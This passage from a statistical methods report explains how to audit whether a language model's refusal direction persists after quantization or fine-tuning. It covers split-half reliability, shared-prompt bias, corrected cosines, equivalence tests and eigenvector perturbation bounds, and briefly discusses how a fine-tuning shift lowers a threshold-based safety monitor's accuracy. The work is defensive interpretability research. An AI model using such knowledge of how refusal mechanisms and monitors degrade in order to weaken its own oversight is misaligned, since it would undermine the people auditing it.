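Varshney applies these measurements to a result from Chhabra and Khalili (2025), *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They compressed the chat version of Llama-2-7B in several ways and extracted the refusal direction again each time. After two forms of quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, the new direction had a cosine of 0.996 with the original. They concluded that quantized models keep the original refusal mechanism. Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, gave cosines of 0.337 to 0.539, but the extraction procedure also picked a different token position in those models.

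Whether 0.996 is high depends on n and on the separation in Llama-2-7B. Nobody in this exchange has measured that separation, so Varshney extrapolates from layer 16 of the Qwen model to Llama's 4,096 dimensions in two ways. One keeps ρ at 61.3, so the separation per dimension falls to 0.96. The other keeps the separation per dimension at 1.565, so ρ rises to 100.

| Prompts per class | Split-half cosine with ρ constant | Split-half cosine with s constant |
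| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.9583 | 0.9839 |
| 256 | 0.9833 | 0.9937 |
| 512 | 0.9916 | 0.9968 |
| 1,024 | 0.9958 | 0.9984 |

With 100 prompts per class, a cosine of 0.996 exceeds both references. With 512 or more, it exceeds the reference for constant ρ but falls below the one for constant s. The published cosine could therefore be higher or lower than the cosine between directions estimated from two halves of one sample in an unchanged model.

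Varshney states that n is not reported, but Chhabra and Khalili give it in their description of the data. They collected 160 prompts per class and used 128 to extract the direction and 32 to evaluate it. For n = 128, R is 0.983 if ρ is constant and 0.994 if s is constant (computed here), so 0.996 is slightly above what two fresh samples would show under either assumption. The harmful prompts came from four collections, which may have made that class more varied than AdvBench alone and lowered the true reference value.

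This makes a large rotation unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller one. Chhabra and Khalili appear to have used the same prompts for both models. If so, the two estimates share much of their error, and their agreement would exceed R if the direction hadn't moved. The right no-change reference would then lie between R and 1, and 0.996 could be above or below it. Varshney's own test on quantized copies of the Qwen model uses a reference measured within each copy.

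### How many prompts an audit needs

Substituting κ = ns² gives R = ns²/(ns² + 2). The table below, calculated for this report, covers three separations. The largest, 0.86, is typical of the early layers in Varshney's measurements, and the other two are illustrative.

| Separation per dimension | n = 16 | n = 112 | n = 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
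| 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used 112 prompts per class. With that many prompts, two independent estimates of an unchanged direction could have a cosine of 0.98 or 0.36, depending on the separation between the two classes.

Turning the formula round gives the sample size for a target reliability:

n = 2R / ((1 − R)s²)

| Separation per dimension | Prompts per class for R = 0.95 | Prompts per class for R = 0.99 |
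| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 3,800 | 19,800 |
| 0.3 | about 420 | 2,200 |
| 0.86 | about 50 | about 270 |

The number of prompts required grows with the inverse square of the separation s, so halving s quadruples the number required. AdvBench's 520 prompts are plenty for a separation of 0.86 but far too few for 0.1.

A difference-in-means direction can be unreliable even when the classes are well separated. In 4,096 dimensions with equal variance, s = 0.1 puts the class means 0.1 × 64 = 6.4 standard deviations apart along the true direction. A classifier that used the true direction would almost never confuse the classes. Yet with 112 prompts per class, R is only 0.36, because sampling noise in the estimated direction adds up over all 4,096 dimensions, while the classifier is affected only by the variance along the true direction.

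Fine-tuning can change a direction's reliability as well as the direction itself. In the Aegis checkpoint, both the gap between the classes and the spread within them had shrunk, and κ depends on their ratio, δ/σ. In a constructed example, a base checkpoint has s = 0.86 and n = 112, which gives an R of 0.98. If the gap falls to a tenth of its size and the spread stays the same, κ falls by a factor of 100 and R drops to 0.29, but if the spread also falls to a tenth, R doesn't change. An auditor therefore has to measure reliability separately in each checkpoint.

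### Closely matched prompts

Harmful requests from AdvBench and ordinary instructions from Alpaca differ in topic, vocabulary and style as well as in harmfulness. All these differences contribute to δ, so Varshney's values are probably among the more favourable an auditor will see. A more careful contrast removes the irrelevant differences, which may also remove much of the separation.

*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) pairs each of 588 harmful requests with a benign one from the same field, such as a request to write malware with a question about how incident responders contain it. Matching topics isolates the refusal direction better, but topic then no longer helps to separate the class means, while variation between topics still adds to the spread within each class. If the separation per dimension fell from 0.86 to 0.3, the auditor would need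 about eight times as many prompts for the same reliability.

Matching can also reduce the noise. When both members of a pair share a topic, their activations tend to deviate from the class means in similar ways, and the subtraction cancels part of the deviation. For n independent pairs, the total noise is tr Σ_Δ/n, where Σ_Δ is the covariance matrix of the differences within pairs. The reliability becomes

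R = δ² / (δ² + tr Σ_Δ/n)

When the members of each pair have a correlation of 0.5 and both classes have equal variance, pairing halves the noise variance. At s = 0.3, this reduces the number of pairs needed for R = 0.95 from about 420 to about 210. The formula and the example are derived here. An auditor with paired prompts should calculate the noise from the differences within pairs and keep each pair together when splitting the sample.

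Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed directions from matched pairs in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each pair joined one question to two answers, only one of which showed the behaviour of interest. Directions from 5 to 30 pairs varied widely, but those from 200 to 500 pairs had cosines above 0.99 with each other. Each of the 36 datasets held 1,000 examples, so random draws of 200 to 500 share a fifth to a half of their members, which raises the cosine above what fresh data would give.

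They also found that the two classes overlapped along the estimated direction in the datasets where steering worked poorly. An auditor can't calculate s from that overlap without also measuring the total variance, because the variance along one direction may be far above the average over all dimensions.

### The variance theorem and near-duplicate prompts

Research on concept activation vectors supplies a general result about this noise. A concept activation vector is a direction that separates examples of a concept, such as striped patterns, from random examples. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, analyzed how much it changes when researchers draw new random examples. For a vector computed as a difference in means, with N random examples whose covariance matrix is Σ_z, they proved that

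total variance of the vector = tr Σ_z / N

The equation is exact for any N and does not require normally distributed activations. Wenkmann and Garreau varied N from 10 to 300 and computed 50 vectors at each value, using image, tabular and text models. The variance fell roughly as 1/N throughout, including for vectors from trained classifiers. The difference in means followed this pattern most closely and was the most stable for a given amount of computing time.

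The theorem treats the concept examples as fixed, so their mean contributes no variance. This suits a researcher with one hand-picked set of striped images. An auditor who wants to generalize beyond one list of harmful prompts has to count the noise from both classes, which restores the second term in the formula for R. The noise from the harmful prompts then limits how much it helps to add harmless ones, which are easier to find. If both classes have the same spread, 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless prompts give the same noise as 2/(1/100 + 1/10,000) = 198 of each, and adding more harmless prompts can't raise that figure above 200.

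The theorem and the formula for R also assume that the prompts are drawn independently, which is not true of near-duplicates. Their activations deviate from the class mean in the same direction, so averaging them cancels less noise. If prompts come in groups of m and the activations within a group have correlation c, the variance of the mean is 1 + (m − 1)c times as large as for independent prompts. In a constructed example with 112 prompts per class, made up of four versions of each of 28 topics, a correlation of 0.6 makes the variance 2.8 times as large, equivalent to having only 40 independent prompts. At s = 0.3, this lowers the reliability to 0.64, from the 0.83 in the table for n = 112.

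A random split into halves hides this problem because it puts versions of the same prompt on both sides. The two estimates then share part of their error, and the split-half cosine comes out too high. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026), a study of sentiment directions, avoids this by keeping all message pairs on a topic in the same half. Its dataset has 25 topics with four pairs each. The study averages the cosine over 100 random divisions of the topics, so the result depends less on any single split.

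Removing duplicates beforehand helps only with those a filter can recognize. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* dropped harmful prompts that shared at least 80% of their combined vocabulary with another in the same category. This filter would not remove a paraphrase in different words. The benign prompts came from a fixed bank of templates, so they may resemble one another more than 588 separately written requests would. For such a set, the auditor can keep all prompts from each template in the same half and see how far the split-half cosine falls.

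## Testing whether a direction moved between two checkpoints

Auditors usually run the same prompts through the base checkpoint and the fine-tuned one. If the harmful prompts happen to include too many about hacking, both estimated directions lean towards hacking. This shared error makes the two estimates more similar, even when fine-tuning has moved the true direction. The reliability R doesn't account for this error, because R describes the agreement between estimates from separate samples.

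### How shared prompts raise the cosine

Let r₁ and r₂ be the true directions in the base and fine-tuned checkpoints, and c the cosine between them. The estimates are r₁ + e₁ and r₂ + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are sampling errors. The expected raw cosine follows in four steps (derived here, with E for an expected value):

1. The dot product of the estimates is r₁·r₂ + r₁·e₂ + e₁·r₂ + e₁·e₂. The two middle terms average zero.
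2. The first term equals c‖r₁‖‖r₂‖.
3. The last term averages zero only if the errors are unrelated. Let q be their correlation, E[e₁·e₂]/√(E‖e₁‖² E‖e₂‖²). It is 0 for separate prompts and close to 1 if each prompt deviates from its class mean in the same way in both checkpoints.
4. A share R of each estimate's expected squared length is signal and 1 − R is noise. Dividing the expected dot product by the square root of the two expected squared lengths multiplied together gives

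expected raw cosine ≈ c√(R₁R₂) + q√((1 − R₁)(1 − R₂))

The table shows three constructed cases with q = 0.95 and the same R in both checkpoints. The last column sets c to 1, which gives the no-change reference for this design.

| R | True cosine c | Signal term | Shared-error term | Expected raw cosine | If nothing had moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
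| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.665 | 0.67 | 0.965 |

In the last case, fine-tuning has replaced the direction with a perpendicular one, but the auditor sees a cosine of about 0.67. Comparing this with the chance reference doesn't reveal the error, since 0.67 is nearly five standard deviations from zero even at an effective dimension of 50. Using R as the no-change reference is even more misleading, because two separate samples from an unchanged model would agree at only 0.3, so 0.67 would look like strong evidence that the direction persisted.

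An auditor can estimate q from the activations already collected. For each prompt, the auditor subtracts the class's mean activation from the prompt's activation in each checkpoint, then takes the dot product of the two deviations. When the classes are equally large, the estimate is the sum of these dot products divided by the geometric mean of the two checkpoints' sums of squared deviation lengths.

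For a published cosine x without a reported q, the formula still gives limits. If both checkpoints have reliability R and q lies between 0 and 1, the true cosine lies between 1 − (1 − x)/R and x/R, or 1 if x/R is larger. Chhabra and Khalili's cosine of 0.996 for quantized models had an estimated R of 0.983 or 0.994, depending on the assumption about class separation. If they used the same prompts for both models, the direction turned by at most about 5 degrees under either assumption. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's cosine of 0.827 is much harder to interpret. At R = 0.98 it would mean a turn of 32 to 35 degrees, but at R = 0.36 it would be compatible with anything from no turn to 59 degrees. (These limits ignore the scatter of individual samples around the expected value.)

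### Multiplying only across disjoint halves

The shared error enters through products that pair a prompt with itself. An auditor can avoid them by splitting the prompts:

1. Divide each class at random into halves A and B, keeping matched pairs and near-duplicates together.
2. Compute a direction from each half in each checkpoint, at the same layer and token position. Call them u_A and u_B in the base checkpoint and v_A and v_B in the fine-tuned one.
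3. Compute three inner products: S_uv = (u_A·v_B + u_B·v_A)/2, S_uu = u_A·u_B and S_vv = v_A·v_B.
4. Repeat with a few hundred random splits and average each of the three inner products.
5. Report the corrected cosine, S_uv/√(S_uu S_vv), and the length ratio, √(S_vv/S_uu).

The errors in halves A and B are independent, so the expected values of the three inner products are r₁·r₂, ‖r₁‖² and ‖r₂‖². Smaller samples make these estimates noisier but don't bias them, so the Spearman–Brown step is unnecessary. In a constructed example with S_uu = 4.00, S_vv = 2.56 and S_uv = 2.24, the corrected cosine is 2.24/√(4.00 × 2.56) = 0.70 and the length ratio is √(2.56/4.00) = 0.80. The direction turned by about 46 degrees and became a fifth shorter.

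Running the same prompts through both checkpoints is still worthwhile. If fine-tuning changed nothing, then v_A = u_A and v_B = u_B, so the procedure returns exactly 1 however noisy the sample is. Errors that the checkpoints share affect the numerator and denominator alike, so they partly cancel, which they would not do with separate prompts.

An ordinary cosine can't exceed 1, because its numerator and denominator use the same two vectors. The corrected cosine combines vectors from different halves, so it can exceed 1. When the true cosine is 1 and the fine-tuned checkpoint adds some noise of its own, roughly half of all samples give a value above 1. The auditor should report a value such as 1.02 unchanged, since rounding such values down to 1 would bias any average.

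The correction becomes useless when the denominator is close to zero. For normally distributed errors spread over 50 equally active dimensions, the standard deviation of S_uu is about 15% of its true value at R = 0.8 and 64% at R = 0.3 (calculated here). At R = 0.3, some samples will give a negative squared length, so the corrected cosine is undefined. Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, propose cut-offs for a related problem, correlating a property of attention heads with the effect of editing them. They call an effect reliable if its split-half correlation is at least 0.6, attenuated from 0.3 to 0.6, and unresolvable below 0.3. These cut-offs are conventions, but the lowest is sensible here too, because a split-half cosine of 0.3 corresponds to R = 0.46, where the estimated direction already contains more noise than signal.

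### The precedent in neuroscience

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when measuring how differently the brain responds to two stimuli. They record a pattern of activity for each stimulus and compute the distance between the patterns. *Representational models* describes how noise biases this distance upward, so that two identical patterns appear to be some distance apart. The same bias lengthens a noisy difference-in-means direction.

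The remedy is to compute the difference between the patterns twice, from independent scanner runs, and take the inner product of the two differences. *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (Walther et al., 2016) compared such cross-validated distances with other measures in simulations and four brain-imaging datasets. Cross-validated distances were unbiased and had a meaningful zero, unlike conventional ones. According to *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements*, the estimates scatter symmetrically around zero when the true distance is zero, so negative estimates of squared distance are normal. S_uu is a distance of this kind, with harmful and harmless prompts in place of the two stimuli.

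*Statistical inference on representational geometries* adds that noise distorts comparisons between distances when some pairs of measurements are correlated. The resulting pattern can reflect the experiment's design more than the brain, and an audit with shared prompts has the same risk.

*Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* made a similar before-and-after comparison, using brain activity for individual fingers across scanning sessions. It took the difference between two fingers' activity patterns, such as the thumb's and index finger's, in one session, multiplied it by the same difference in another, and averaged over 36 combinations of runs. This is the counterpart of S_uv, except that the study also weighted the measurements by their noise covariance. S_uv falls both when a direction turns and when it shrinks, so an auditor needs S_uu and S_vv to tell the two apart.

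Walther and colleagues found that the weighting can improve reliability, but it is hard to apply in an audit because it requires inverting the sample covariance matrix. With 4,096 dimensions and a few hundred prompts, that matrix has no inverse. An auditor would have to regularize it and use the same matrix for both checkpoints. Otherwise, a change in the weighting could be mistaken for a change in the direction.

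### How much shared samples inflate similarity

*Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* measured the inflation for whole representations by comparing language models on image captions, using centered kernel alignment, a similarity score from 0 to 1. Across 120 pairs of models, the median score was 0.574 when both models received the same caption and 0.193 when they received different captions of the same image. With video clips, the medians were 0.525 and 0.070.

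Using separate captions removes the inflation, but noise still lowers the similarity. Correcting for this with inner products across disjoint sets of captions raised the medians to 0.865 and 0.763. The raw scores on shared captions were therefore too low in these cases, even though sharing had inflated them. The paper treats the correction as undefined when an estimated denominator isn't positive, and doesn't interpret a statistic if this happens in more than a tenth of the resampled datasets. For one early layer, the correction raised the score from 0.004 to 0.919, a result the paper rejects because the denominator was close to zero.

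Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, examined difference-in-means directions for emotions in Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. Each direction came from 800 recordings by ten speakers. When Kuli built the directions from separate groups of five speakers, the anger direction from one group had a cosine of 0.65 with the anger direction from the other and 0.60 with the surprise direction. If surprise repeats about as well as anger, 0.65 is about the highest cosine the two emotions could reach, and the corrected cosine is about 0.60/0.65 = 0.92.

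Kuli attributes roughly a third of the apparent similarity between emotions to shared speakers, because the cosines were higher when every direction used all ten speakers than when each used five. But using fewer speakers also makes each direction noisier, which lowers the cosine even if the larger samples had no error in common. The corrected cosine would separate the effect of this noise from the effect of sharing speakers.

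Shared data can inflate ordinary correlations in the same way. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, a model's uncertainty about a question had a rank correlation of 0.66 with how much irrelevant text changed its accuracy. The correlation fell to 0.21 when the study measured the two quantities on separate trials.

### Dividing by the reliabilities

If two estimates come from separate samples, q is 0 and the expected raw cosine is c√(R₁R₂). An auditor can then divide the observed cosine by √(R₁R₂) to recover c. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, applied this correction to 14 small language models. Directions from different models can't be compared by a direct cosine because the models' activations differ in width. Within each model, Vicidomini therefore found a direction separating true from false statements for each of 33 categories of fact, such as a person's mother tongue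 or a country's continent, and recorded the 528 cosines between pairs of these directions. The correlation between two models' lists of cosines measures how similar the arrangement of categories is in the two models.

To measure reliability, Vicidomini repeated the analysis of each model with four random samples of statements. The lists correlated at 0.764 to 0.917 across samples, counting only categories in which the direction separated true from false reasonably well. Two models with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90 should agree at no more than √(0.80 × 0.90) = 0.85, even if they share the same arrangement. When each pair's agreement is divided by its ceiling, the mean over all 91 pairs of models is 0.798.

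Vicidomini used different samples for the two models in the main comparison and measured the effect of matching them as a control. For Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-3B, matching raised the correlation by 0.035 (standard error 0.016). An auditor shouldn't treat this as the typical inflation. Given those models' reliabilities of 0.875 and 0.797, the shared-prompt formula gives a q of only about 0.2 (calculated here), as the two models come from different developers and respond differently to the same sentence. A base checkpoint and its fine-tuned version probably have a much higher q.

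The correction fails if the auditor applies it to directions estimated from shared prompts. In the constructed case with R = 0.8 and c = 0.7, the raw cosine is 0.75, and dividing it by 0.8 gives 0.94, which makes a turn of 46 degrees look like one of 20. The reliabilities also have to match the sample size used for the raw cosine. Two separate full samples would give a raw cosine of 0.56 in this case, but the split-half cosine would be 0.67, and dividing by it would give 0.84 instead of 0.70. Basavaraj and Kumar divide pooled correlations by half-sample reliabilities this way, and accordingly call their adjusted values a diagnostic and not a calibrated estimate.

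A corrected value above 1 may mean that the assumptions behind the correction have failed, which is how Vicidomini interprets it. Sampling noise alone can also produce such a value when the true agreement is close to 1.

Directions can move even when their arrangement stays similar. When Vicidomini removed the full stop at the end of each sentence, the overall truth direction had a cosine of 0.474 with the original, a turn of more than 60 degrees, but the arrangement of the categories still correlated at 0.775. Rotating all the directions together leaves the cosines between them unchanged, so comparing arrangements can't detect that movement, which is what an auditor is looking for.

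### Varshney's test on quantized models

Varshney tested whether simulated quantization to 8-bit (INT8) or 4-bit (INT4) weights had moved a refusal direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using the same 89 prompts per class to extract the direction from the full-precision original and each quantized copy. Varshney then split the prompts in half 200 times and, within each model, measured the cosine between the directions extracted from the two halves.

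| | INT8 | INT4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine with the full-precision direction | 0.9999 | 0.9647 |
| Mean split-half cosine within the quantized copy | 0.9827 | 0.9803 |
| Mean split-half cosine within the original | 0.9825 | 0.9825 |
| Result | No movement detected | Rotation detected |

Under Varshney's rule, a direction has rotated if the cosine is more than two standard deviations below the split-half cosine within the quantized copy. For INT4, the standard deviation over splits was 0.0052, so the threshold was 0.9803 − 0.0104 = 0.9699, and the observed cosine of 0.9647 is below it. The rule uses the standard deviation over splits rather than the much smaller standard error of their mean because the 200 splits reuse the same prompts and aren't independent.

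The reference comes from within the quantized copy because quantization can add noise as well as move the direction. Any change in activation that is the same for all prompts cancels when the auditor subtracts the class means. The part that varies from prompt to prompt remains as extra sampling error, which a reference from the original model would miss. Here the split-half cosine fell by only 0.0022 from the original to the INT4 copy, too little to explain the lower cosine.

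Varshney points out that the rule is conservative. The directions from the two checkpoints are computed on the same prompts, so their errors largely cancel if nothing has moved, while the errors of two disjoint halves don't. Each half also contains only half the prompts. For both reasons, the split-half cosine is lower than the true no-change reference, so the cosine between checkpoints has to drop further to count as a rotation.

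Applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the split-half cosines gives reliabilities of about 0.99. With those values, the shared-prompt formula implies that the rule, whose smallest detectable deficit is 0.0104, misses rotations below about 12 to 14 degrees, depending on q. It also implies that the INT4 direction turned by about 13 to 15 degrees and the INT8 direction by about one degree at most (all calculated here). The INT8 result is a much stronger finding than the rule's "no movement detected", though it is an estimate without an interval.

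### From quantization to fine-tuning

A fine-tuned checkpoint needs its own noise estimate, just as a quantized copy does, but Varshney's decision rule works less well for fine-tuning. It worked for Qwen because the reliability was about 0.99. In the constructed case with R = 0.8 and c = 0.7, the raw cosine (0.75) is above the split-half cosine (0.67), so the rule detects no movement even though the direction turned 46 degrees. With R = 0.3 and perpendicular directions, the raw cosine is 0.67 and the split-half cosine is 0.18, so the rule fails to detect that the direction was completely replaced. The corrected cosine avoids this failure because it doesn't rely on comparing these two cosines, only one of which is inflated by shared error.

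The correlation q doesn't transfer either. Varshney warns against using even the INT8 result to set the reference for INT4, whose weight error was 17 times as large. Fine-tuning runs vary at least as much, from a few LoRA steps to full retraining on new data, so an auditor should measure q for each pair of checkpoints or use a method that doesn't need it.

Neither the corrected cosine nor the length ratio can detect a change in which fine-tuning shifts all activations along the refusal direction by the same amount, because the shift cancels in the difference of class means. A safety monitor with a fixed threshold would still fail. In Varshney's test on artificial data, a large shift left the ranking of the examples unchanged but lowered the monitor's accuracy from 0.735 to 0.550, and resetting the threshold recovered 91% of the loss. When the signal had weakened, resetting the threshold recovered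 only 17% to 37%. To distinguish the two cases, an auditor can project every prompt onto the base direction in both checkpoints and regress the fine-tuned values on the base values. A pure shift changes the intercept, while a weaker signal lowers the slope.

### No movement detected and equivalence

A test that detects no movement may simply have had too few prompts. Varshney therefore recommends against writing "preservation" unless the auditor has run an equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance. The standard method is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), which reverses the usual burden of proof:

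1. Before looking at the results, choose the largest change that would still count as unimportant, for example a length ratio between 0.80 and 1.25.
2. Test the hypothesis that the true value is at or below the lower limit.
3. Test the hypothesis that it is at or above the upper limit.
4. Claim equivalence only if both tests reject at the 5% level.

This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely within the margin. For a cosine only the lower limit has any effect, since the true value can't exceed 1. The next table uses constructed results, a margin of 0.95 and normally distributed errors. (Intervals for real corrected cosines need more care, and a later section covers them.)

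| Corrected cosine | Standard error | 90% interval | Movement detected? | Within the margin? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.931 to 1.029 | No | Undecided |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.974 to 1.006 | No | Yes |
| 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.954 to 0.986 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.801 to 0.899 | Yes | No |

The first two results would both conventionally be reported as "no significant change", but only the second supports a claim that the direction persisted. In the third, the direction moved detectably, but by an amount the auditor had already declared unimportant.

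*Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* reports an inconclusive test of the difference between two kinds of alignment, using a margin of 0.05 set before the main analysis. The estimated difference was 0.058, with a 95% interval from 0.045 to 0.072. Because the interval includes the margin, the data established neither a gap larger than the margin nor equivalence.

An auditor who can't show equivalence can at least report how large a change the test would probably have detected. Basavaraj and Kumar approximate the smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection as 2.9 standard errors. For a corrected cosine with a standard error of 0.03, that is a drop of 0.087, or a turn of about 24 degrees.

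The margin should depend on how the direction will be used. At a cosine of 0.95, a monitor that still uses the base direction picks up 95% of a signal along the new one. But ablating the base direction leaves √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 31% of that signal. A margin acceptable for monitoring may therefore be too wide for an audit that relies on ablation.

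## Perturbation bounds and the spectral gap

A difference-in-means direction is an average, so its error shrinks predictably as an auditor adds prompts. The error of a subspace from principal component analysis also depends on the spectral gap between the eigenvalues kept and those left out.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose the activations have variance 1.00 along one axis and 0.98 along the other, with no correlation. The top eigenvector then lies along the first axis. Now suppose the covariance between the axes becomes 0.02. The top eigenvector of a symmetric 2×2 matrix with diagonal entries a and c and off-diagonal entry b makes an angle θ with the first axis, where tan 2θ = 2b/(a − c).

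| Variances | tan 2θ | Rotation of the top eigenvector | Cosine with the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 and 0.98 | 0.04/0.02 = 2 | 31.7° | 0.85 |
| 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.04/0.50 = 0.08 | 2.3° | 0.999 |

The same small change rotates the top eigenvector by about 32 degrees when the eigenvalues are nearly equal and by about 2 degrees when they are far apart. The plane that the two eigenvectors span doesn't move in either case, so an auditor who kept both components would see no change.

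Sampling error alone can easily reach 0.02. For two independent, normally distributed activations with variances near 1, the sample covariance has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.02 with 2,500 prompts.

### The Davis–Kahan theorem and its statistical variant

A perturbation bound limits how far a subspace can rotate when its matrix changes by a given amount. Let Σ be the true covariance matrix, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and let Σ̂ be its estimate from the prompts, with eigenvalues λ̂₁ ≥ λ̂₂ ≥ …. The error matrix is E = Σ̂ − Σ, and ‖E‖ is its operator norm. Let θₖ be the largest principal angle between the subspace of the top k eigenvectors of Σ and that of Σ̂. The theorem that Davis and Kahan published in 1970 gives

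sin θₖ ≤ ‖E‖ / (λₖ − λ̂ₖ₊₁)

whenever the denominator is positive. It contains one true eigenvalue and one estimated eigenvalue. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, proved a bound that contains only true eigenvalues:

√(sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θₖ) ≤ 2√k ‖E‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁)

This bounds all the angles together. For the largest angle alone, the factor √k is unnecessary. By Weyl's inequality, no eigenvalue moves by more than ‖E‖, so the Davis–Kahan denominator is at least the true gap minus ‖E‖. If ‖E‖ is at most half the gap, the denominator is at least half the gap, and therefore

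sin θₖ ≤ 2‖E‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁)

If ‖E‖ is more than half the gap, the right-hand side exceeds 1. No sine can exceed 1, so the inequality still holds but gives no information.

The proof is short for a single eigenvector. It follows the argument of Yu and colleagues, with v₁ as the true top eigenvector, v̂ as the estimated one and θ as the angle between them:

1. Since Σ̂v̂ = λ̂₁v̂ and Σ = Σ̂ − E, the vector Σv̂ − λ₁v̂ equals (λ̂₁ − λ₁)v̂ − Ev̂.
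2. Each of the two terms has length at most ‖E‖, the first by Weyl's inequality and the second by the definition of the operator norm. The vector's length is therefore at most 2‖E‖.
3. Write v̂ as cos θ v₁ + sin θ w, where w is a unit vector perpendicular to v₁. Because Σv₁ = λ₁v₁, the part along v₁ drops out, and the same vector equals sin θ (Σw − λ₁w).
4. Σ stretches w by a factor of at most λ₂, so Σw − λ₁w has length at least λ₁ − λ₂.
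5. Together, these give sin θ (λ₁ − λ₂) ≤ 2‖E‖.

In the two-dimensional example, ‖E‖ is 0.02. With a gap of 0.50, the bound is 0.08, or 4.6 degrees, which is twice the actual rotation. With a gap of 0.02, the bound is 2, which is too large to rule out any rotation, although the eigenvector turned by only 32 degrees.

The second theorem suits statistics because the true gap is a fixed property of the population. To use the original version, a statistician must first show that the random eigenvalue λ̂ₖ₊₁ is unlikely to come close to λₖ. Yu and colleagues found published work that had assumed a true-gap version without justifying it. An auditor doesn't know the true gap, but the theorem holds for any two symmetric matrices, so Σ and Σ̂ can exchange roles. The auditor can then divide by the observed gap, λ̂ₖ − λ̂ₖ₊₁, which leaves only ‖E‖ unknown.

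### How large the covariance error is

Koltchinskii and Lounici (2014), in *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators*, showed that for normally distributed data with mean zero, the expected error has the order of magnitude

‖E‖ ≈ C λ₁ max(√(r/n), r/n), where r = tr Σ / λ₁

Here r is the effective rank, n is the number of prompts, and C is an unspecified constant. The formula gives both an upper and a lower bound, with a different constant for each. The upper bound also holds for other distributions whose tails are about as thin as the normal distribution's.

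Older bounds use the number of dimensions d in place of the effective rank r, which makes them far too large when a few directions hold much of the variance. The effective rank is never larger than the effective dimension, which sets the chance reference, and can be much smaller.

Heavy-tailed activations, in which a few prompts produce extreme values, can make the error larger than the formula implies. An auditor could borrow a remedy from Kim and Jung (2025), *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis*. They compute the covariance from the differences between pairs of data points, after shrinking the long differences or scaling them all to the same length. For elliptical distributions, a family that includes the normal distribution and many heavier-tailed ones, this keeps the eigenvectors and their order but changes the eigenvalues. The auditor would therefore have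 to take the gap from the covariance matrix of the rescaled differences, and treat both checkpoints the same way.

### A power-law example

Suppose the i-th eigenvalue is λᵢ = 1/i in 4,096 dimensions, and the auditor has 500 prompts. This constructed spectrum has an effective dimension of 48. Its eigenvalues add up to 8.9, and since λ₁ is 1, the effective rank is 8.9 as well. If we set the unknown constant C to 1 for illustration, the covariance error is √(8.9/500) = 0.133. (With d in place of r it would be 8.2, about 61 times as large.)

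The gap after the k-th eigenvalue is 1/k − 1/(k + 1) = 1/(k(k + 1)), which shrinks quickly as k grows. The table gives the bound 2‖E‖/gap on the sine of the largest angle.

| k | Spectral gap | Bound with 500 prompts | Prompts needed for a bound of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.53 | about 570 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 1.6 | 5,100 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 3.2 | 20,500 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 8.0 | 128,000 |
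| 10 | 0.0091 | 29 | 1.7 million |

For the top component, the bound allows a rotation of up to 32 degrees. For the top ten components, the bound on the sine of the angle is 29, which is uninformative because a sine cannot exceed 1. The auditor would need about 1.7 million prompts to bring it down to 0.5. The bound for k = 10 is also uninformative with other spectral exponents. It is still 29 for a spectrum of 1/i^1.3 and rises to 43 for a flatter spectrum of 1/i^0.7.

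Measured spectra suggest this kind of decay is realistic. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, describe power-law decay as ubiquitous in vision and language tasks. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured it in two open model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia. They recorded the final layer's activation at the last token of 15,000 text sequences and found that the eigenvalues fell roughly as a power of their rank. They estimate that such measurements need about 10,000 samples, many more than most audits use.

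Fine-tuning can change how quickly the spectrum decays. Li and colleagues followed the spectrum through the three training stages that turned Llama-3.1-8B into Tülu 3.1. It became flatter in the first two stages, which trained the model on example answers and then on preferred versus rejected answers, and steeper in the third, which used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The gap at a given k can therefore change even if no direction moves, so an auditor has to calculate the bound separately for each checkpoint.

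Choosing a wider model is unlikely to give a larger spectral gap. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained small models with feed-forward layers (the part of each layer that processes tokens separately) of eight different widths. The effective dimension of those layers' activations grew only as width to the power of about 0.4 to 0.6. A second measure, which gives more weight to small eigenvalues, grew almost in proportion to width. The extra width thus mostly added directions with little variance, which lengthens the tail of the spectrum without opening a gap near the top.

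### An empty bound does not show that the subspace is wrong

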